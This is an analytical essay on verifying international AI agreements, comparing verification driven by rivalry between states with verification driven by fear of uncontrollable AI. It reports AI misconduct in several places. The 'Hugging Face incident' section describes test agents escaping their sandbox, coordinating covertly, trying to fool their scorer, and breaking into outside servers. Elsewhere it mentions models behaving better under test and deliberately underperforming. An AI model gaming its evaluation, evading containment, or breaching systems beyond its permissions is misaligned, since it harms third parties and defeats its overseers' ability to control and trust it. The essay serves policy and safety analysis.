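# Shared fear of uncontrollable AI as a reason for verification, apart from rivalry between states

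## Background on verification, cheating and loss of control

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States that limit their weapons by treaty usually want it because they can't rely much on a rival's promise that nobody can check. Researchers now study how verification could work for agreements that limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A government might want such checks because it fears that another state will secretly use AI to gain power over it. It might also want them because it fears that someone, possibly its own engineers, will build an AI system that nobody can control.

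### Verification, cheating and breakout

What counts as cheating depends on what the parties have promised. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider two promises that states could plausibly make: not to train AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation (or without a licence), and not to run data centres above an agreed size. They assume that a state breaking either promise is actively trying to hide it.

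They list ten ways to catch such a cheater and sort them by how much cooperation each needs. A state can use satellites, customs records, financial intelligence, power-grid data and informers on its own. Inspectors need the host's permission to enter a data centre, a chip factory or a developer's offices. Chips that report their own location or usage require rules that bind manufacturers.

No single method is foolproof, so Wasil and colleagues rely on combining several. If five methods each had a hypothetical 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre, and they failed independently, all five would miss it about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). But the methods' failures would often be linked, which makes a miss more likely. For example, a cheater who spreads the work over many small sites makes both satellites and power meters less effective.

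Verification always has some chance of missing a violation, so it matters how long the violation goes undetected. *Undetected cheating* is a violation that the other parties do not discover in time to respond. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for warning that is reliable and comes before the cheater has gained any meaningful advantage. They note that the same requirement came up in a 1946 report on atomic energy.

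A *breakout* is a secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit, made before others can respond. The *response window* is the time between the discovery of a breakout and the point when a response would come too late. Suppose a state needs nine months of forbidden training to reach a dangerous system, and inspectors notice after five. The other parties then have four months to protest, impose sanctions or resort to sabotage. If they need six, the inspectors have found the breakout too late. Better satellites would widen the window, and so would a lower limit, because a cheater would have more training to do between crossing the limit and reaching a dangerous system.

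A government might sign an agreement knowing that it could miss some violations, because the alternative may be no agreement at all, under which nothing is forbidden. Closer inspection can also expose secrets, and Wasil and colleagues expect concerns about privacy and sovereignty. A small violation may do no harm if the other side can still respond to it, and a fair chance of exposure may deter cheating. American arms-control officials called such tolerant standards "adequate" and "effective" verification.

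### How developers build frontier AI, and what leaves a trace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. To build one, a developer first installs many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The chips and the processing capacity they supply are called *compute*. In a training run, the chips process very large collections of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units whenever the model makes mistakes. Those strengths, the model's *weights*, are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. After further rounds of training, staff test what the model can do and how it behaves. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over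 100 independent experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries.

The physical part of this work is much easier to observe from outside than the digital part.

| Stage | What an outsider could check | How a cheater could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Customs records, large purchases, the output of chip factories | Making chips at home, using older ones, buying through shell companies |
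| Data centres | Heat and cooling equipment in satellite images, power use, the site itself if inspectors may enter | Building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water, siting the centre in a power plant |
| Training runs | Power use, activity logs on the chips, the developer's records | Spreading the run over smaller sites |
| Weights | Very little | Copying the file |
| Tests | Results, if the developer grants access | Showing inspectors a model that behaves better under test than in use |

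The first three rows draw on Wasil and colleagues. For the third, they add that an inspector inside a data centre probably can't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one unless the chips log their own activity.

Recent changes have made the lower rows matter more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have drawn more of their gains since January 2025 from later rounds of training and extra compute at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. A cap on the size of the main training run misses part of that progress. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous system could pass a test even with an inspector present.

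### Loss of control, misuse and a rival's deliberate use

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. *Uncontrollable AI* is a system that no developer could keep or regain control of.

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as worded in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A treaty based on the European wording would forbid much more than one based on the report's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety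 Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them.

Loss of control differs from misuse and from a rival's deliberate use because nobody with authority over the system wants what it does. In misuse, a person does harm with an AI system that works as that person wishes, as when a criminal asks for malicious code and gets it. A rival's deliberate use is the same thing done by a government for reasons of state, for instance to break into another country's military networks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) likewise treats loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in as separate routes to catastrophe. The categories can overlap, however. A person could deliberately release a highly autonomous system, a case that the Singapore document includes,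 and nobody might be able to call it back.

### How likely experts think it is

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Barnett and Scher, of the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are among the most alarmed. They call loss of control the "default" outcome if developers build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) in the near term, and they think human extinction would probably follow. Their reason is that developers understand little about how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them.

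The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much less alarming assessment: current systems lack the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks, though they are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Its evidence stops before December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers some of the stronger models released later and still draws a similar distinction. Researchers have seen AI systems use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios, but have not seen evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control.

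Neither judgement is given as a percentage, and the two do not strictly contradict each other, because Barnett and Scher are talking about a system that does not exist yet, while the less alarmed assessments are about systems that do. The dispute is over how soon today's systems will lead to the one Barnett and Scher describe, and whether developers will have learned to control their systems by then. The worry is also common inside the industry. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 frontier developers and corporate leaders issued a statement in July 2026 warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Chinese and Western scientists have jointly proposed red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should be allowed to have or show.

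### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, lost control of some of its systems for several days. It was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an *agent* (an AI model that acts on a computer by itself) a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open internet connection but could reach an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

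OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible by accident. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to complete them. On 8 July, one agent found that it could create folders in the package store. Other agents could read the folder names, so it used one to ask for help. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that later exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in this way. The three spent six days at OpenAI on an inquiry for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

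Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed on the public internet for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. By the next afternoon agents were using previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, and they reached 41 of the company's production data-processing servers, copied private code and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines.

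All of it was useless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check. The two accounts differ slightly on motive. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly looking for clues to how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this much earlier. According to the company's technical report, a team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The package store crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The decisive alert came on 19 July, after agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, investigators connected the agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI stopped the tests,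 shut down the family of research models behind the attack and locked away their weights. It found and shut down one remaining version on 29 July.

This is strong evidence about control. OpenAI, a leading developer, had built and tested its barriers, but its agents got past them by chaining together flaws the company did not know about, and no person had ordered them to do so. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes more broadly that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The slow discovery may matter more for verification than the escape. OpenAI had full access to its own machines and still took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. A foreign inspector would have less access, and could not safely rely on even an honest declaration from a developer that everything is under control.

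The incident is weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. People regained control by ordinary means within days of noticing the problem. It therefore falls short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it arguably met the European one for a while. The agents were trying to get a high test score. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents declined to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of those active on the message board when the attack took off joined in.

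The missing safeguards also matter. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm over a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both figures itself, after it knew what to look for. The agents' petty motive doesn't settle whether they would have done graver harm in other circumstances, a question outside the scope of the METR inquiry. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control.

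### Why the motive might matter

Suppose two governments study this incident and agree to inspect each other's data centres. The first wants to be sure the second is not secretly pulling ahead, while the second wants to be sure that nobody, itself included, is running agents that no one could shut down. Their inspectors might count the same chips and read the same power meters, but the governments' different reasons for wanting verification may affect what they are willing to show, what chance of a missed violation they will accept, and how tempted they are to cheat.

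## Two reasons to demand verification

A state may demand checks for two reasons. It may want to stop another state from secretly gaining power over it, which is *verification against a rival*. It may also want to stop anyone, including its own side, from building uncontrollable AI, which is *verification against loss of control*.

Two hypothetical questions help to show why a government wants verification. If it would still want checks even knowing that its rival would always keep control of any AI the rival built, it fears the rival. If it would still want checks, including on its own laboratories, even knowing that the rival would never use AI against it, it fears loss of control.

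A government can demand verification both because it fears uncontrollable AI and because it fears its rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They argue that the danger of takeover by an AGI with goals at odds with human values rests on different assumptions from the danger of world domination by people whose AGI obeys them, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the other.

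In practice, the two reasons lead to different answers on five points.

| | Against a rival | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to watch | The rival, and anyone who might pass it a system | Every developer able to build such a system, at home or abroad |
| What counts as a violation | A hidden gain in power over others | Building a system that its developer cannot control, secretly or openly |
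| Who suffers | The states left behind, while the cheater gains | Potentially everyone, including the violator |
| Which capability matters | Relative: how far ahead the rival is | Absolute: how capable the system is, whoever owns it |
| Inspecting one's own laboratories | A price to pay for access to the rival's | Part of the purpose |

Governments could sign the same treaty for different reasons. Inspectors cannot measure whether a system is controllable, so a treaty would probably limit something easier to check, such as compute. The signatories would then react differently to a breach. Suppose a state trains a model with 20 per cent more compute than the treaty allows but remains two years behind its rival. The rival might ignore the breach if it feared only for its lead, but if it feared loss of control, it would want to know whether the state can control the new model, even with a two-year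 lead of its own.

They would also disagree about progress in controlling AI. A government that fears loss of control would welcome better methods from any country, and they might justify a higher limit. But a government that fears its rival could be alarmed if the rival made a breakthrough in control, because controllable AI makes a better weapon.

A government that fears losing control of AI needs some way to inspect its own country's laboratories, because developers may not know what their systems are doing, as in the Hugging Face incident. A domestic regulator could do much of this work without admitting foreign inspectors, though other states would want some evidence that it had been done.

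### Fear of a rival that keeps control

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a proposal for reassuring America's adversaries, deals almost entirely with fear of a rival. Patell and Guest imagine that the United States develops AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work well before anyone else does. Other governments might then fear that the United States will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible. But the fear of it could be enough to start a preventive war, especially if a government expected the United States to threaten its country's survival, which they call "trampling". They distinguish trampling from threats to humanity as a whole.

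The AI in this scenario does what its owner wants, and the other governments worry about how the winner will behave. To reassure them, the United States would try to signal credibly that it would not trample them even if it easily could. It could keep building AI. Patell and Guest treat a decision not to develop superintelligence as a separate strategy, outside the scope of their paper.

A country can easily promise restraint, but other countries will find the promise hard to believe. A penalty that seems heavy today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Leaders also change, and those who sincerely reject domination now may want it once they can achieve it.

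Patell and Guest use a simple game to show which signals could work. Let *V* be what an aggressive United States would gain by attacking its adversary, and let *m* be what it gives up to make its signal credible. If it loses *m* only when it breaks its promise, even an aggressive government will keep the promise as long as *m* is at least as large as *V*. If it gives up *m* in advance, it can't recover *m* by keeping the promise, so an aggressive government can make the sacrifice, wait until it has the advantage and then attack. An upfront sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of peaceful intentions. *V* could also exceed ordinary penalties, such as a ruined reputation.

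They therefore consider stronger measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Most ambitiously, it could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities or refuse to use them against other countries. Adversaries would then have to verify that the systems they know about have these limits and that no secret systems exist.

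Patell and Guest admit that the United States would not come close to accepting the strongest measures today. They are more hopeful about partial reassurance, because a government that is unsure whether America will gain such an advantage, or would abuse it, may need only a little more confidence to hold back from war. Their case is theoretical, so it can't be used to determine how much reassurance any real government would need.

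None of this reassurance would help much against AI that its owner cannot control, because the American government cannot keep promises about a system that does not obey it. One guarantee proposed to reassure rivals might even increase the danger. AI systems already help to develop their successors, so a lasting guarantee would require each generation to pass its limits on to the next. That would probably mean stopping people from changing the systems' goals later, and researchers often think people need that ability to reduce the risk of accidents.

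### Relative and absolute gains

Scholars of international relations have long argued over a similar distinction between *absolute gains*, or how much an agreement would benefit a state, and *relative gains*, or whether it would benefit that state more than others. If a trade deal would add two per cent to one country's income and five per cent to its rival's, the first country would gain in absolute terms but might still refuse the deal because it would fall behind in relative terms.

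Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that liberal theorists had misunderstood why states find it hard to cooperate without a world government. He was a realist, from the school that stresses conflict and each state's need to provide for its own security. In teaching material on China and the United States, the Open University quotes his view that states are acutely sensitive to any loss of relative capability because they want to survive. It suggests that either country might sacrifice economic growth if it looked only at relative gains.

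A state that demands verification to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage is concerned with relative gains, since such an advantage is by definition a lead over others. Fear of losing control of AI is a separate reason for verification because it concerns absolute outcomes. If an uncontrollable system ruined both countries equally, neither would have gained on the other, so a government that cared only about the gap between them would have no reason to prevent it.

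No real government is likely to think that way, even on Grieco's own reasoning. He argues that states watch their relative position because they want to survive, and an uncontrollable system could threaten their survival even if no rival gained anything. A realist can therefore want verification against loss of control without believing that states have become more generous or trusting.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. They matter much less if the situation, measured in absolute gains, is not already a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both complied. They matter less still when there are more than two competitors. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and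 Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions.

Snidal's result is only partly encouraging for AI. The United States and China are the main competitors, so his two-state case is the more relevant one. Extra competitors might not help much. In an ordinary contest among many states, a country that gains slightly less than its partner can still pull ahead of the others. But that lead would matter little if the partner acquired a decisive strategic advantage, because the partner could then dominate every other state.

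His point about the prisoner's dilemma is more hopeful. If fear of a shared catastrophe removed the gain from cheating, even governments that cared about their relative position might cooperate more easily. Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, likewise models concern for relative gains as something that varies, along with states' behaviour and the chances of cooperation, rather than as a fixed preference.

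### Common interests and common aversions

The political scientist Arthur Stein studied cooperation by asking what states have in common. His *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) describes two situations in which self-interested states do better by deciding jointly.

In a *dilemma of common interests*, states acting separately reach a result they all like less than one they could have reached together. One of Stein's examples is arms control, where both sides prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race but each is tempted to cheat. An agreement must therefore define cheating, make it observable and set out procedures for verification.

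In a *dilemma of common aversions*, states want to avoid the same outcome but may disagree about how. Stein compares this to two cars arriving at a crossing. Neither driver wants to crash, but each would rather the other waited. A right-of-way rule solves the problem and needs no policing, because a driver who ignores it is likely to crash.

Verification against a rival fits the dilemma of common interests if both states value the benefits of restraint for themselves. Stein says that states seeking only relative gains have nothing "in common", and so no reason to cooperate. Grieco criticised him for assuming that states care about absolute gains while claiming to start from a realist view of international politics. The criticism matters here because a government that cared only about its lead would want limits that held back its rival more than itself, rather than equal ones.

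Loss of control looks like a common aversion, since presumably no government wants a system that nobody can restrain. Unlike the crossing, however, it may still require verification. For Stein, an agreement enforces itself only if a state that breaks it suffers at once from its own action. A developer that crosses an AI limit might see no harm for months, or ever, and could keep the breach secret. It might also misjudge the danger and believe its system was under control.

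Stein warns against a similar mistake, that of treating the overgrazing of common pastures as a shared aversion. He classes it as a dilemma of common interests because each farmer would rather help ruin the pasture than hold back while others use it up. A government would be in the same position if it preferred to risk catastrophe with its own AI rather than leave the risk, and the possible prize, to a rival.

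States want to avoid the same outcome, as in Stein's common aversions, but they would still need the kind of checks that Stein associates with arms control. Some of those checks would be meant to find mistakes as much as cheating. Stein's own example of international aviation rules suggests why. The rules require every flight control centre to have enough English speakers on duty, so that pilots can always talk to someone. No controller wants a collision, but an airline would still have good reason to ask whether a centre had enough staff.

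### Four test cases

The two reasons are easier to tell apart with examples than from their definitions alone. In the following cases, several states have agreed not to build AI above a certain level of capability.

If a rival secretly builds a powerful AI system that it fully controls, a government that fears that rival faces its worst case, since the rival has hidden a gain in power and can use it at will. A government that fears only loss of control has a weaker complaint. The rival has broken the agreed limit, but the danger the limit was meant to prevent has not occurred. In practice both governments would protest, because outsiders would see a secret breach and have only the cheater's word that the system was safe. If the rival could prove that its control was complete and would last, only the government that feared its power would still have reason to object.

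A state's own company might build an AI system that the company cannot control. A government concerned only with its rival would see no breach by the rival, and might even prefer to keep the failure quiet. A government that fears loss of control would consider this as serious as the same failure abroad. Its inspections have to cover domestic companies, or they will miss a failure they are meant to catch.

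If two rivals race openly, at parity, with unsafe systems, a government that fears a hidden lead can relax somewhat, because nobody has one. It would still want to check that the parity was real. Patell and Guest mention preserving an international balance of AI capabilities as one way to reduce the risk of preventive war, and two equally reckless programmes could satisfy that aim. A government that fears loss of control would consider both sides in violation. Their openness gives everyone good evidence of the danger but does not make either system safer.

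If a third country breaks the limit, a government that fears rivals will care which country it is. It may tolerate a breach by an ally, or by a state too weak to turn its new system into power, but treat the same breach by an enemy as an emergency. To a government that fears losing control of AI, the country's alliances don't matter. That government would need an agreement to cover every state able to build the system, not just the two leading powers. Both fears can still lead to the same policy, since leading powers often have their own grounds for keeping newcomers out.

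A government's protest against a rival's secret programme is therefore weak evidence of its motives. Its response to a failure at home, or to an open race it is not losing, is better evidence.

### When only the rival seems careless

Some governments may fear losing control of AI but expect it to happen only to a rival, because they think the rival is careless and their own developers are careful. This looks like shared fear, because their officials would speak of a danger to all humanity and might mean it.

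Such a government would adopt a policy much closer to rivalry. It would want inspectors in its rival's laboratories but see little use for them in its own. It would want to widen its lead to make it more likely that the careful side develops advanced AI first. It could treat a risky experiment as research at home but as a violation abroad. Its view of who would suffer is the only thing it clearly shares with a government that fears loss of control everywhere.

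This combination of beliefs is plausible because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, many people who favour a race accept that badly designed AGI might resist human control. A popular answer, especially among leading AI companies, is to solve that problem first and then build only systems that act as intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Someone who holds both views can come to see faster development as a safety measure.

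A government that believes its rival is more careless could be right. Developers may differ greatly in how careful they are, and inspecting the worst one would then remove much of the danger. But the government can't establish that its rival is more careless by inspecting only the rival.

Two governments could also easily hold this belief about each other. Both would then fear a catastrophe and demand to inspect the other's AI development while hurrying their own. Neither could easily tell whether the other's fear was sincere or a pretext for slowing a rival, since the demands would be the same in either case.

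A state's offer to accept equal inspections would be some evidence that it fears uncontrollable AI, but a state that feared only its rival might make the same offer in order to inspect that rival. Checks that a government imposes on its own developers without a foreign state asking are better evidence, though governments also regulate companies for other reasons, including political control.

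## Whether inspections for safety can be kept apart from rivalry

Two governments that agree to equal inspections still have to decide what foreign inspectors may see. If inspectors could confirm that a country's AI was under control without learning how strong its AI programme was, rivals could cooperate on safety while still competing. Some checks that researchers have proposed come close to this, but others fall far short.

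| What inspectors would check | Which fear it serves | What a competitor could learn | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Both | How much compute the country has, and where | Site visits could start now; remote tracking needs more secure chips |
| Training runs | Both | Methods, pace, bottlenecks, links to military work | Mostly years away |
| Tests of models | Both, depending on the test | What the best models can do | Early pilots; the tests themselves are weak |
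| Safety evidence | Mainly loss of control | How a developer builds, guards and uses a model | Immature |
| Incident reports | Mainly loss of control | A failure, and sometimes the weakness behind it | Little new technology needed, but omissions are hard to spot |

### Counting chips

Inspectors could start by visiting data centres to count the AI chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Chips might later report their own location by measuring how long they take to exchange signals with servers around the world. But each chip would sign its reports with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

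Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding hidden sites. Factories are easier to watch because fewer than 20 make the relevant chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, a leading AI chip when they wrote, draws about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide it. Twenty such clusters could share a training run that would otherwise need a single, very visible site with 100,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a site with the power of 10,000 H100s, and it lists deliberate concealment as needing more study.

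An inventory of chips reveals less than an inspection of what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, point out that an inventory contains no model weights or algorithms. An enemy could use the addresses in the inventory to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

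However, a chip inventory shows relative strength, because the number of chips a country has largely determines how much AI it can train and run. Even governments that cared only about safety would be giving each other one of the most useful figures in a race.

### Checking a limit on training

Suppose a treaty bans any training run that uses more than 20 units of compute, and a country's chips can supply 100 units a year. If inspectors can account for 85 units of permitted work, at most 15 are left, too few for a banned run. If they can account for only 70, the remaining 30 could have been used for one.

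A cap on training requires the same chip accounting whether a government fears a rival's hidden lead or uncontrollable AI. In either case, the government has to rule out a large secret training run, so it needs to know how many chips there are and what nearly all of them were used for.

In two of the futures that Scher and Thiergart imagine, inspectors would watch compute for very different reasons. In one, an AI system escapes, copies itself onto rented servers and launches a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The United States and China then limit training because they fear worse, though each still worries that the other will race ahead. In the other, China threatens war because it fears that America will be the first to build superintelligence, and the two countries agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. The main difference between the inspections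 is that they would cover both countries after the escape, but mostly the United States after the threat of war.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known data centres ran no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters of chips remain hidden. A sensible cheater would target whichever task the inspectors did worst, so excellent monitoring of known sites helps little if hidden ones are easy to build.

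Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips could log what the chips do, devices attached from outside could intercept the data passing between chips, and external sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly, but nobody knows how many people would talk. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

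Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. Rivals would struggle to agree on one. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, so an honest developer might declare 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to distinguish these repeated calculations from hidden work.

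Some methods need less access. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed for a training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would have to monitor the connections but would not need to see any code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence, but they would need other methods to work out what the chips had computed and whether the treaty allowed it.

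Most checks on training would reveal a great deal. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites are used for national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. The same cluster may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and other kinds of computing.

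### Testing models

Testing a model measures its dangerous abilities more directly than counting chips does, but inspectors first have to know that they are testing the right model. They can compute a short digital fingerprint from its weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. The developer also wants to keep the weights secret, and the inspectors don't want the developer to learn the test questions.

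Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, could protect both the model's weights and the test questions. The two sides examine a testing program in advance, then supply the weights and questions in encrypted form. The chip runs only that program and signs the result. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", an inspector has almost no way to smuggle out the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. However, Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break current versions of confidential computing.

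A test can serve the shared fear of losing control of AI, rivalry between states, or both, depending on what it measures. Everyone should want to know whether a model resists being shut down. That resistance is more dangerous if the model can also break into networks, so a government that cared only about control would want to test for both. But a rival would also want to know whether the model can break into military networks. Reporting only that a model passed would at least hide from the rival how far below the limit it was.

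### Why behaviour is harder to verify than quantity

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts inspecting AI with inspecting missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off, and experts on either side could check the reading against the same physical standard. No instrument gives a comparable reading of the harm an AI system might do.

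If an agent disables its own off switch in a single test, inspectors know that it will do so under at least some conditions. But no number of clean tests proves that an agent never will. If a system misbehaves in one of every 1,000 uses, a thousand independent tests would miss this about 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Even that figure assumes that the system behaves the same way under test as in real use.

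Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors may not know how to draw out all of a model's abilities, and that the developer or the model itself may deliberately make it perform badly. They think it may be impossible to prove that inspectors have seen everything a sufficiently advanced system can do.

Hidden chips pose a similar problem, because inspectors can't search an entire country. But chips come from a small number of factories, so inspectors can compare the number made with the number declared and look for the missing ones. They can't check a model's behavior this way, because nobody has a list of everything a model might do.

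### Reviewing safety evidence

A treaty could instead require developers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the system is too weak to cause one, that safeguards contain it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Inspectors could then check that the developer had trained the model as planned and switched on the promised safeguards. They would still have to judge whether following the plan would produce a safe system.

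Safety cases address loss of control more directly than chip counts do, but they reveal at least as much sensitive information, since they may describe a model's design, training data, safeguards and intended uses. A treaty that relied on safety cases would also have to ensure that nobody was developing advanced AI without one, and inspectors would need chip accounting to check that.

### Incident reports and shared tests

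An incident report can warn other countries without revealing how far ahead anyone is. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI could have told foreign governments that its agents had set up a message board, and developers elsewhere could have searched their own systems for one. The warning would have revealed that OpenAI's agents were capable of this and that its defences had a hole, but not its weights or how many chips it had. A government might therefore still want to delay such a report until engineers had fixed the hole.

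Scher and Thiergart think shared, anonymous channels for reporting incidents could build trust without exposing very sensitive information. But a government cannot easily know whether a rival is hiding incidents, has not yet noticed them, or has had none.

Shared testing methods depend less on honesty. If Chinese researchers publish a good way to test whether an agent will evade monitoring, American developers can try it on their own models and keep the results private. The method would work just as well if China were breaking every other promise. Sharing methods can therefore help a government that fears loss of control, even if it does not trust its partner, but it does little for a government that fears only its rival, because that government learns nothing about the rival's models.

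However, neither reports nor shared tests can show that a country is keeping to a limit. To confirm that, governments would need some of the more revealing checks.

### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely limit their weapons by agreement because states refuse inspections that would also reveal things that could help an enemy in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

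In one model of arms control, a state inspects another that might secretly arm. The chance of catching a violation must be at least *L* to deter cheating. Greater openness raises that chance but also exposes more military secrets. If the chance rises above *H*, the inspecting state would do better to exploit those secrets, by attacking or by building up its own arms, than to keep the agreement. A deal that depends on inspections is therefore possible only if *L* is no higher than *H*. If deterrence requires a 70 per cent chance of detection but the secrets become too exposed at 50 per cent, no set of inspections will satisfy both sides.

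If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, this conflict would not arise, and the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even after he had suspended his weapons programmes, and the United States took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. They argue that he was protecting himself. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that ran his personal security while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

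The INF talks had a better outcome. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept such inspections at home. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but reveal no technical details about other missiles. Both governments came to see the risk as small and signed. These cases are good evidence that exposed secrets can block a deal, though they can't show how often this has happened.

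*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley uses it to compare missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to recognise from outside, with biotechnology, where the same tank might produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. AI compute seems to lie between these easy and hard cases. A large data centre is also easy to see, but to find out what it is doing, an inspector has to get much closer to its owner's secrets.

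Better monitoring technology does not necessarily solve the problem because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues, it can also make espionage easier. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict inspectors, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and the other side demands more access.

### What shared fear changes

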